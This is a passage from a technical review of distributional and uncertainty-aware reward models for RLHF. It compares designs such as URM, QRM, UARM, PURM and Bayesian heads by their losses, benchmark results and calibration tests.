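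The sum may be the better choice for a reward, since a mixture would treat the response as if half the users cared only about safety and half only about helpfulness. But the sum hides conflict between attributes. The combined distribution can have separate peaks only if the distribution for at least one attribute does. For example, if helpfulness has a 40% chance of 0 and a 60% chance of 4, safety is certain to be 2, and the two are weighted equally, the combined reward has a 40% chance of 1 and a 60% chance of 3.

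Adding quantiles also assumes that the attributes always rise and fall together, so a response at the top of its range for one attribute is at the top for all of them. URM instead assumes that the attributes are independent. QRM's assumption gives the reward the largest variance possible for the given attribute distributions. For two equally weighted attributes with the same shape and a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is 1 under QRM's assumption and 0.71 under independence.

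### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also train a model with the quantile loss, on a single rating per response, such as helpfulness. They call their method UARM. It uses the median as the reward and adds conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts intervals on held-out data until they contain the required share of actual outcomes. The procedure for 90% coverage is as follows:

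1. Set aside 20% of the rated training responses and train the quantile model on the rest.
2. Use the predicted quantiles to divide the range of possible ratings into bins of equal probability. Eleven quantiles from 0 to 1 give ten bins, each with a predicted probability of 10%.
3. For each held-out response, find how many adjacent bins it takes to cover the actual rating, always using the narrowest group of that many bins.
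4. Sort these counts and choose the one that covers 90% of the held-out responses. With 999 responses, this is the 900th smallest count.
5. For a new response, output the narrowest group containing the chosen number of bins.

If the predicted quantiles are accurate, nine of the ten bins are enough, but an overconfident model may need all ten. Every response uses the same number of bins, so the interval is wider for responses whose quantiles are further apart.

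If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the intervals will contain the rating at least 90% of the time on average. But coverage could be 100% on the easiest four-fifths of responses and 50% on the rest. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the predicted quantiles become exact and that every rating distribution has a single peak, which excludes divisive responses.

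Policy training weakens even the average guarantee, because the policy's responses become less like those the developer held out. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The guarantee also covers ratings rather than real quality, so if raters score long answers too highly, an interval can contain every rating and still be too high.

The choice of the median matters for divisive responses. If 60% of people rate a response 3 and 40% rate it 0, its median is 3, so UARM would rank it above a response that everyone rates 2.9. QRM ranks by the mean, which is 1.8 for the first response, so it would reverse the order.

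### Categories and the cost of a near miss

A reward model can also predict the share of people who would put a response in each of several categories. This is an example of label distribution learning, which trains a model to match the full distribution of people's labels instead of the majority label. If three of five people choose the first category and two choose the second, the training target is 60% for the first and 40% for the second.

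*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) does this with six categories that combine helpfulness and harmlessness. Its model, DPRM, replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with an optimal transport loss. Cross-entropy is:

loss = −(q₁·log p₁ + … + q₆·log p₆)

Here q is the actual share of people who chose each category and p is the predicted share. In the paper's example, 90% of people choose the first category and 10% the second. Suppose two models both predict 80% for the first and 10% for the second, but one puts the remaining 10% on the third category and the other puts it on the sixth. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.43, although the first model's mistake is much smaller.

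Optimal transport measures the least work needed to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If neighbouring categories are 1 apart, moving 10% of the probability from the third category to the first takes 0.2 units of work, and moving it from the sixth to the first takes 0.5. The developer has to set these distances, which includes deciding how serious a mistake about harmlessness is compared with one about helpfulness.

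This loss needs several people's judgments of each response. With only one judgment per response, it would train the model to remove the spread from its predictions. Suppose 60% of people choose the first category and 40% choose the sixth, but the model trains on one person's choice at a time. The average loss is 2.4 for predicting the true split, but only 2.0 for predicting the first category with certainty. Average cross-entropy is still lowest at the true split, so it is the better choice when each response has only one label.

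Dorka describes DPRM as learning only from which response people preferred, but its loss compares distributions for one response at a time.

To rank responses from category probabilities, the developer must give each category a value and average the values, weighted by those probabilities. With values from 5 for the first category down to 0 for the sixth, the response in the paper's example would score 4.9.

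### A distribution over the last layer's weights

Bayesian linear heads measure epistemic uncertainty. Many different sets of output weights fit the preference pairs almost equally well, and a response's reward is uncertain if it varies widely across those sets. *RewardUQ* describes a common version, which starts by assuming that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero. The developer trains the output layer with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights, which gives the most probable weights, w, and the reward used for ranking, w · h.

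A Laplace approximation then describes the other plausible weights by a normal distribution around w. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the data determine the weights precisely, and where it is flat, many values fit. For preference pairs:

H = λI + sum over pairs of p(1 − p) · d·dᵀ

uncertainty = √( hᵀ · H⁻¹ · h )

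Here d is the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, λ is the strength of the starting assumption, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the hidden state has only two features, and the dataset has 100 pairs whose responses differ by 1 in the first feature and never differ in the second. If λ is 1 and we leave out the factor p(1 − p), H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. A response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/101), or about 0.10, while one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. The method therefore flags features that don't vary within the preference pairs, but not a bias that all the pairs share. If the first feature is length and annotators favoured long answers, the model will reward length with very little uncertainty.

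*RewardUQ* also leaves out p(1 − p), so that developers can add new pairs to H without recomputing the old terms. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses then has no effect on H, because it only reverses the sign of d. The uncertainty depends on which responses the dataset compares, not on how annotators judged them, so it contains no aleatoric part. Its absolute size is too small, because leaving out p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, overstates the information in each pair. To compute upper and lower bounds, the framework multiplies the uncertainty by an adjustable factor, which can correct the overall scale.

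A response's uncertainty can also come mostly from features it shares with every other response to the prompt. In the two-feature example, suppose response A is (1, 1) and response B is (0, 1). Each has an uncertainty of about 1, almost all from the second feature. That feature cancels out of the margin, so the margin's true uncertainty is 0.10. *RewardUQ* bounds the preference probability by comparing one response's upper bound with the other's lower bound. This adds the two uncertainties and makes the range for the margin about 20 times too wide. Calculating the uncertainty from the difference h_A − h_B would avoid the problem.

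The method takes little compute and memory. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, H has about 17 million numbers, and the developer needs only one fine-tuned model. But it captures uncertainty only in the last layer's weights. If the backbone doesn't represent the difference between a true claim and a false one, no distribution over the output weights will reveal it. Some researchers apply the same approximation to LoRA adapters, so that the uncertainty also covers part of the backbone.

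An ensemble of output heads estimates something similar by training several sets of weights. *RewardUQ* uses small neural networks as heads and penalises each one for moving away from its initial random weights. The penalty reduces the risk, noted earlier for linear heads, that the members all converge on the same solution.

### Sparse, non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, divide the reward into 1,024 factors:

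r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄φ₁₀₂₄

The activation θ measures how strongly a factor is present in a response, and the weight φ is the factor's importance across all responses. Neither can be negative, and the design pushes many of their values close to zero.

Both θ and φ are random. The model uses the hidden state to predict a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers, for each activation. Each weight also has its own Weibull distribution, but it is the same for every response. At each training step, the model samples both, calculates the rewards of the two responses in a preference pair, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term penalises the KL divergence between these distributions and simple prior distributions. To get the mean reward, multiply each factor's average activation by its average weight and add up the results. This mean is a natural score for ranking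 responses.

Duan and colleagues attribute the randomness in θ to aleatoric uncertainty and the randomness in φ to epistemic uncertainty, but there are reasons to doubt this. Standard Bayesian training would give the penalty on θ a weight of 1 for each response, but they use 0.00001. The spread of θ therefore depends almost entirely on the preference loss, which shrinks it on correctly ranked pairs, as in PURM. The distribution of φ is the same for every response, so it can help identify an unfamiliar response only if that response strongly activates factors with uncertain weights.

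The randomness and sparsity may still help prevent overfitting. Duan and colleagues argue that sparse weights suppress spurious factors such as length. A spurious factor gives the same loss as a real one if both predict the labels equally well. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, though, the correlation between reward and length was 0.49 with a Bradley-Terry model and 0.12 with their model.

They also argue that non-negative factors are easier to interpret. They had GPT-5 describe what the factors with the largest weights detect, and its descriptions include meaningless output and compliance with unsafe requests. Because no weight can be negative, a factor that detects bad responses can only raise their rewards. Either some of GPT-5's descriptions are wrong or other factors have to offset the increase.

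### Labels, uncertainty and cost

The uncertainty column shows the uncertainty each design's training can capture, which is sometimes less than its paper suggests. Resource use is relative to that of one scalar model.

| Design | Labels needed | Kind of uncertainty | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM, maximum likelihood | Attribute ratings | Aleatoric, mixed with prediction error | A few more outputs |
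| URME | Attribute ratings | Epistemic from gaps between members, aleatoric from their variances | Three models to train and run |
| PURM | Preference pairs | Mainly aleatoric, only partly determined by the pairs | One more output, random draws in training, and comparisons with other responses |
| QRM | Attribute ratings, plus preference pairs for the gating network | Aleatoric, mixed with prediction error | 361 linear models and a gating network |
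| UARM | Ratings, with 20% held out | Aleatoric, mixed with prediction error and adjusted for average coverage | A small output network and one calibration step |
| DPRM | Several people's category labels per response | Aleatoric | Six outputs and a transport calculation in training |
| Bayesian linear head | Preference pairs | Epistemic, for the last layer only | One large matrix to build and invert |
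| Bayesian non-negative model | Preference pairs | Both in principle, but weakly tied to either | 1.3% more training time with 8 billion parameters |

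## Do distributional models rank responses more accurately?

Distributional models rank responses only slightly more accurately than scalar models, if at all. In the closest comparisons, replacing a scalar output with a distribution can raise or lower benchmark accuracy, usually by less than two points. Distributional models look better than this on leaderboards because the models there also differ in backbone, training data and starting weights.

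### How much the starting model contributes

Dorka's largest quantile model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, came second in the RewardBench 2 table that Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025. It scored 76.7, higher than every scalar model in the table. But Dorka had built it on a scalar model from Skywork that already scored 75.3.

Lou and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter URM from a scalar Skywork model. It scored 92.9 on the original RewardBench, compared with 92.5 for the Skywork model. They took URM's lead over ArmoRM and a 340-billion-parameter model as evidence for modelling preferences as distributions, but the scalar model also beat both. They built another URM on FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. It scored 89.9, slightly below the 90.4 they list for ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was trained on more rating datasets.

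Even URM's 0.4-point gain over Skywork's model is doubtful. URM's gating network was trained on the first version of Skywork's preference data, which overlaps with RewardBench. Skywork now recommends the cleaned version for anyone evaluating on that benchmark. Without the gating network, URM's four section scores average 92.6, just 0.1 points above the Skywork model it started from.

Dorka reports a much larger gain for the original QRM, which scored 91.2 on RewardBench against 83.6 for FsfairX, the model it started from. The 83.6 seems to include older test sets that QRM's score leaves out, since FsfairX's four section scores in the same table average 84.7. Measured against that average, QRM gained 6.5 points. ArmoRM, which started from the same model but predicts a single number for each attribute, scored 90.8, a gain of 6.1. Most of QRM's improvement therefore probably came from the attribute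 ratings and the gating network, which ArmoRM also has.

A fair test would use the same backbone, starting weights and data for both models, and change only whether the output is a distribution. No published comparison fully meets this standard, but several come close.

### Closer comparisons on the original RewardBench

QRM scores 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench. It scores 1.7 points higher on hard chat, 0.7 on reasoning and 0.3 on easy chat, but 1.1 lower on safety. The standard error of one RewardBench score at this level is about 0.6 points. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores also has a standard error of about 0.6, so QRM's lead could easily be due to chance.

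The size of QRM's lead over ArmoRM also depends on which safety score one uses for ArmoRM. Lou and colleagues list 90.5, while Dorka lists 92.2. With the lower figure, the lead would be 0.8 points. In QRM's favour, Dorka used at most 60,000 responses per attribute, although some of the rating datasets contain 200,000 or more.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) gives a cleaner comparison. All its reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained for 2,000 steps, and PURM and its Bradley-Terry baseline used the same four preference datasets. The paper also tested an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and BRME, an earlier design with several output heads that each predict a reward and a variance.

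| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 94.7 | 48.8 | 75.3 | 94.0 | 82.9 |
| PURM | 96.4 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 96.3 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 96.1 | 50.2 | 78.6 | 96.4 | 84.8 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 95.5 | 49.6 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 84.0 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 94.6 | 47.8 | 73.9 | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| BRME | 88.8 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 91.7 | 81.4 |

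PURM beats its scalar twin in all four sections and by 1.3 points overall. That is about two standard errors if the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, so the difference is borderline. (The overall scores seem to give each pair roughly equal weight instead of averaging the sections, so they aren't comparable with other papers' RewardBench scores.)

Sampling error also doesn't account for variation between training runs, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models trained with the same settings. On RewardBench 2, the scores differ by 0.9 points in one pair and 1.0 in the other. A 1.3-point gain from one run of each method could therefore be largely due to the random seed.

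If the gain is real, it is a good argument for using PURM to save compute. PURM scored 1.3 points above a single Bradley-Terry model, while the ensemble scored 1.9 points above it but needed five models. Predicting a variance isn't enough by itself, though, because BRME scored 1.5 points below the plain Bradley-Terry model. All six models were also close to chance on hard chat, where Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model scores 87.3, so these results may not carry over to stronger reward models.

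### URM's best version barely predicts a spread

Lou and colleagues ran the most direct test. They replaced URM's distributional output layer with one that gives a single number per attribute and kept the other components the same. They compared this deterministic version with URM trained by maximum likelihood, which learns a spread, and with URM trained by regression on random draws from its predicted distribution. The table shows RewardBench scores for both starting models.

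| Version | From Skywork | From FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, unchanged | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Deterministic | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |
| Regression on random draws | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |

The maximum-likelihood version scores 0.3 and 0.7 points below the deterministic one. The first gap is about as large as the reported variation and the second is somewhat larger, so learning the spread may have slightly reduced accuracy and shows no sign of improving it.

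One reason distributional models might rank responses less accurately is that maximum likelihood divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so responses with a wide predicted spread have less influence on the mean. For the same error, a response with a predicted standard deviation of 2 has one-sixteenth the influence of a response with a standard deviation of 0.5. This helps if the rating of the high-variance response is unreliable, but if the rating is correct and the response is merely hard to judge, the model learns less from the examples that would improve it most.

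Lou and colleagues' scoring could also have disadvantaged maximum likelihood. They describe URM's rewards as random draws and don't say whether they used the means instead for RewardBench. If two responses have mean rewards 1 apart and each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, random draws would put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time.

Regression on random draws beats the deterministic version by 0.9 and 1.6 points, well beyond the reported variation. But this loss penalises any spread, and Lou and colleagues report that sigma shrinks to around 0.01 during training, on ratings that run from 0 to 4. Sigma is probably the standard deviation. If so, a random draw almost equals the mean, and the version that ranks best is in practice a scalar model.

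Its advantage must come from something else that happened in training. For a reward drawn as μ + αs, where α is random noise with an average of zero and s is the standard deviation, the slope of the squared error with respect to the mean is:

slope = 2(μ − R) + 2αs

The first part is the gradient from ordinary regression on the rating R, and the second averages out to zero. Sampling therefore leaves the mean's target unchanged and adds noise to the updates, which fades as s shrinks. Lou and colleagues also credit the noise, which they think makes the model more robust. They didn't try adding noise of a fixed size to the deterministic version, which would show whether a learned distribution is needed.

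Weight averaging may also explain some of the gain. Lou and colleagues built their final regression version by averaging the weights of two training runs. In a separate test on FsfairX, averaging helped the regression version a lot and the deterministic version slightly, but made the maximum-likelihood version worse, so they didn't average that one. They don't say whether the deterministic scores in the ablation come from averaged models. If those models weren't averaged, part of the 0.9 and 1.6 points comes from averaging.

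### Matched pairs on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 allows a fairer comparison because most of its prompts are new and Malik and colleagues ran all the models themselves. Their table includes three distributional models and the scalar models on which those were built. According to Dorka's model cards, both QRMs started from the cleaned Skywork models with the same backbones. *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward model design, confirms that URM extends Skywork's Llama model.

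Malik and colleagues also tested LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. *Label Distribution Learning for Reward Model*, by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as predicting a distribution over ratings. The developers turn each rating into a bell curve, so a response rated 3.5 also counts partly as a 3.4 or a 3.6. They chose the spread of these curves themselves and didn't measure how much raters disagreed. The model card lists Google's Gemma 2 27B as the base model, with no mention of training from Skywork's reward model, so we know only that the two models share a backbone.

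In each cell below, the distributional model's score comes first.

| Distributional model | Scalar model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 94.4 / 94.3 | 76.7 / 75.3 | +1.4 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 / 92.5 | 73.9 / 73.1 | +0.8 |
| QRM v2, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 / 93.1 | 70.7 / 71.7 | −1.0 |
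| LDL, Gemma 2 27B | Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B (same backbone only) | 95.0 / 94.3 | 72.5 / 75.3 | −2.8 |

The average change across the three confirmed pairs is +0.4 points. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each change is about 1.2 points, so none of the three can be distinguished from chance. The correlation is probably higher for models that share a backbone. If it were 0.8, the standard error would fall to about 0.75 points, and QRM's gain of 1.4 points would still be just under two standard errors.

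Small changes to a scalar model's training data matter just as much. Skywork's two Llama models score 1.4 points apart (73.1 and 71.7), and the main known difference between them is that Skywork removed about 5,000 contaminated pairs from the newer model's training data.

QRM changed the reward models' scores noticeably in some domains, but in opposite directions. In the focus domain, which tests whether a response answers the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter QRM gained 3.7 points over its starting model and the 8-billion-parameter one lost 5.0. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. If predicting quantiles made a model better at spotting off-topic answers, both should have improved.

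Mathematics is the only domain where all three models improved on their starting points by at least one percentage point. They gave five, two and two extra correct answers out of 183.

These pairs still aren't perfectly matched, because each distributional model also had further training on attribute ratings. To separate the effect of that training from the effect of predicting distributions, someone would have to train ArmoRM-style scalar outputs on the same Skywork backbones with the same ratings.

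LDL ranked first among these models on the original RewardBench but third on RewardBench 2, where it scored 2.8 points below Skywork's model. That gap is probably too large to be sampling error alone, although different starting weights could explain it. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark.

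### Results on other benchmarks

Outside RewardBench, QRM does much worse than the Skywork model it started from. Liu and colleagues report that QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 65.0 over seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the Skywork model. The seven include both versions of RewardBench, where QRM is slightly ahead, so it must trail by an average of about nine points on the other five.

The size of this drop is surprising because Dorka froze the backbone, so both models compute the same hidden states. The drop must come from the new output layers, the gating network or how the evaluators ran the model. A gating network trained on a narrow set of prompts could plausibly choose poor attribute weights for unfamiliar prompts. That would be a problem with this model's design more than with predicting quantiles.

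LDL averages 71.0 on the same seven benchmarks, almost the same as Skywork's model, so its deficit on RewardBench 2 doesn't extend to the other benchmarks as a group.

The earlier results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues were also mixed. With graded labels, their mean-and-variance model beat Bradley-Terry by up to 1.6 points, while their rating-distribution model trailed it by 1.9.

Several designs from 2026 don't settle the question because they make other changes besides making the reward distributional. Duan and colleagues report that their Bayesian model generalises better than strong baselines, but it also builds the reward from sparse, non-negative factors, which could improve generalisation even if every factor were a fixed number rather than a distribution.

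*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also adds information. Its model predicts a mean and a variance and learns from the share c of annotators who prefer the first response, instead of a single winner. It also uses ratings of individual responses from another reward model, a language model or people, sorted into three classes. A scalar model can learn from the annotators' shares as well. With a margin of m in favour of the first response, its loss is:

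loss = −c · log σ(m) − (1 − c) · log(1 − σ(m))

If three out of five annotators prefer the first response, this loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, where the scalar model predicts a 60% preference for it. A fair baseline would get the same vote shares and extra ratings as the distributional model.

### Using more than the mean

Dorka argues, reasonably, that accuracy benchmarks miss the main advantage of a distributional model because they reduce its output to one number. A scalar regression model and a distributional model trained on the same ratings both estimate the same average, so with unlimited data, ranking responses by the mean would give the same order for both. Predicting a distribution can improve ranking only if it helps the model learn that average from limited data, or if the developer ranks by something other than the mean.

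Ranking responses by something other than their mean score has rarely improved accuracy. In the PURM paper's tests, penalising variance lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 84.8 to 84.0, and using the worst-case score lowered it to 82.4, below that of a single Bradley-Terry model. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked by a low percentile, their models resisted jailbreaks better but were no more accurate on helpfulness, and one version lost two points. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, subtracting a penalty for downside risk did improve a Llama judge's accuracy, but only by 0.6 points.

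Caution may still be useful despite these results. On most benchmark prompts one response is correct, so a rule that avoids divisive responses has little chance to help. Preferring safer or less divisive responses is also a different goal from ranking accuracy, and needs a different test.

### Whether noisy labels would favour distributions

Lou and colleagues expect their maximum-likelihood version to do better on real-world data of uneven quality than on HelpSteer2, which its developers processed carefully. Preference training has a plausible mechanism for this too. Suppose that, for a pair it ranks in agreement with the label, a model predicts either a margin of exactly 2 or an equal chance of 0 and 4. For a pair it ranks against the label, it predicts either a margin of exactly −2 or an equal chance of 0 and −4. The table shows how strongly each pair pushes the mean margin towards the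 annotator's choice.

| Pair | No spread | With spread |
|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with the model (mean margin 2) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Label contradicts the model (mean margin −2) | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Without a spread, a label that contradicts the model's prediction affects training about seven times as much as one that agrees with it. Adding a spread reduces this ratio to about three. The distributional model therefore needs fewer correct labels to offset an annotator's mistake, but it learns more slowly when the contradictory label is right.

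The best available test with conflicting labels is the jailbreak experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. When responses were ranked by mean score, the mean-and-variance model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the scalar model on helpfulness, and the categorical model was 2 points less accurate. Two consistent but conflicting instructions are different from random mistakes, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit when annotators are careless.

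*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* came close to testing the effect of random labeling mistakes. The researchers reversed different shares of the training labels and trained PURM, the Bradley-Terry ensemble and BRME on the altered data. They report how the models' uncertainty changed, but not how accurately they ranked responses. Comparing the accuracy of PURM and a single Bradley-Terry model at each level of noise would test the defenders' claim directly.

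## Does the predicted uncertainty track the model's errors?

Predicted uncertainty tracks errors only weakly in the most careful test so far, which used ensembles. Distributional models have done better in their developers' own tests, but many of those tests only compare average uncertainty between datasets, without checking whether the model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is higher.

### Four kinds of test

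Expected calibration error compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. The researcher sorts preference pairs into bins by the probability the model gives to the response it ranks higher. In each bin, the gap is the difference between the average probability and the share of pairs the model ranked correctly. For example, with 1,000 pairs:

| Average predicted probability | Pairs | Ranked correctly | Gap |
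|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 55% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 80% | 0.15 |

The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs: 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.085.

Calibration matters in training when a policy learns from scores that are meant to be probabilities of success. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for coding agents, shows that the calibration error at each score multiplies the policy's update. If attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed only half the time, training favours them too strongly over attempts with accurate scores.

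This metric tests aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, and a scalar model can do well on it. The metric can also hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 75% for a set of medical pairs and an equally large set of cooking pairs, but ranks 55% of the medical pairs and 95% of the cooking pairs correctly. Its average accuracy is 75%, so the bin has no gap, although the model is badly overconfident about medicine.

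The second test discards the most uncertain cases and checks whether accuracy rises on the rest. This is the most direct test of whether uncertainty tracks errors, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is responsible. It also needs a baseline, because a scalar model already gives a measure of uncertainty in the margin between the two responses' scores. A margin near zero implies an almost 50% chance of error. A predicted spread is useful in this test only if it identifies errors better than the margin does.

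Researchers can test aleatoric uncertainty by reversing a known share of the training labels and retraining the model, which should become more uncertain because the labels conflict. They can test epistemic uncertainty by scoring data on subjects or in languages missing from the training set, where uncertainty should be higher than on familiar data.

### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new output layer, and trained it on a random half of the training pairs. They fine-tuned the whole network for each member, so the members could differ in more than their output layers.

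The ensemble was first used to choose which pairs to label, picking one from every 16 random pairs up to a total of 4,096. One rule chose the pair with the least certain prediction, another the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, and a third followed a randomly chosen member. None did significantly better than picking pairs at random, even though the models' preference probabilities were well calibrated.

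That could have happened because all the pairs were equally informative. To test the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. Because they knew the probability behind each label, they could measure each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the oracle's.

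The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The paper suggests that the members may have been too similar because they shared a pretrained model, which fits the later finding that separately pretrained reward models disagree more. The experiment covered one task and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

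*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) also found that an ensemble's members varied more in their predictions when the ensemble was wrong. It tested a five-member ensemble on 37,614 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, using a synthetic oracle for the correct answers. The variance of the members' predicted probabilities averaged 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble disagreed with the oracle and 0.0057 where it agreed.

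Some of that difference would appear even if disagreement contained no information beyond the margin. If the members' margins have a standard deviation of 0.4, the variance of their probabilities is about 0.010 when the average prediction is 50%, but about 0.001 when it is 90%. Errors are also most common near 50%. The researchers would need to compare pairs with similar margins to find out how much information disagreement adds.

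### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. It tests four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) on a frozen backbone
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- dropout on a policy trained with DPO, where a response's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it, and 20 random dropout masks give 20 rewards
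- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone

The study used two families of backbone: the general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 0.6 to 8 billion. It limited the LoRA and dropout methods to models with at most 4 billion parameters because of the compute required. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's earlier data (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000), and the test set was RewardBench.

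Each method gives every response an interval around its reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score then rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = confident and right / (right + 0.2 · wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 · right)

The following example applies the formula to four made-up models, each tested on 1,000 pairs.

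| Model | Right (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, useful uncertainty | 800 (400) | 200 (40) | 0.37 |
| 80% accurate, always confident | 800 (800) | 200 (200) | 0.40 |
| 90% accurate, useful uncertainty | 900 (450) | 100 (20) | 0.42 |
| 90% accurate, always confident | 900 (900) | 100 (100) | 0.62 |

The two models with useful uncertainty are confident on half of their correct predictions and only a fifth of their wrong ones, but they score below equally accurate models that are always confident. A high ranking score therefore doesn't show that a model's uncertainty is informative. The 0.2 in the formula is there to balance accuracy against the quality of the uncertainty. Replacing it with 0 would give the two models a score of 0.30 and the always-confident ones 0, but the score would then ignore accuracy.

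The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but the MLP ensemble beat it when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both frozen-backbone methods improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, but from plain Qwen3 they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the network.

*RewardUQ* sensibly recommends starting from a trained reward model, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better uncertainty estimates. The Skywork models had already learned from 26 million preference pairs, so they also ranked more responses correctly, which directly raises the ranking score.

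Scores improved less and less as backbones grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration error was mostly below 0.10 for all four methods. A separate measure, for the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability, was mostly below 0.04 but rose sharply for the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. This measure only penalises bounds that are too narrow, so a model that gave a range from 0 to 100% for every pair would get a perfect score.

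The comparison leaves out Gaussian and quantile heads, so it doesn't test URM, PURM or QRM. It assumes that each response has one true reward and that all randomness comes from people's choices. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning to measure the uncertainty estimates separately from the effects of policy training.

### Gaussian and quantile heads

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares a Bradley-Terry model with a Gaussian model trained on preferences to predict a mean and a spread. The two models had similar accuracy and calibration on RewardBench and on human preference pairs from PPE. The Gaussian model's spread was also strongly correlated with its mean, so it added little information to the reward. The spread and mean became less correlated only after the researchers added coarse ratings of individual responses.

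Graded preference labels can improve calibration without a distributional head. In the same experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on them tended to be better calibrated than those trained only on the winner of each pair. A dataset that records only the winner makes a 51% preference look the same as a 99% preference. Hahami and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry loss for this and recommend the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But a Bradley-Terry model can learn from the percentages if the dataset keeps them.

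The strongest evidence for a distributional head comes from Pan and colleagues' test of their quantile model, UARM. They discarded the most uncertain half of the test responses, those with the widest predicted intervals, and measured how much of the variance in the remaining ratings the model explained (R²). For a baseline model without uncertainty estimates, they discarded a random half.

| Dataset | Baseline, random half | Deep ensemble | Best other method | UARM |
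|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, with a small lead over the best alternative and a much larger one over the ensemble. However, each method made its own reward predictions, so some of UARM's lead may come from better predictions instead of better uncertainty. The results don't include R² on the full test sets, which would help check this. The test and training responses also came from the same datasets, so the results don't cover the shift in responses that policy training causes.

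### URM and the multiplication questions

Lou and colleagues tested whether URM and its ensemble, URME, give higher uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar inputs. They used multiplication questions with random numbers as the unfamiliar data, because language models are often poor at arithmetic. The familiar data were responses from URM's training set that had consistent ratings. The predicted variances and the gaps between ensemble members were both much larger on the multiplication questions.

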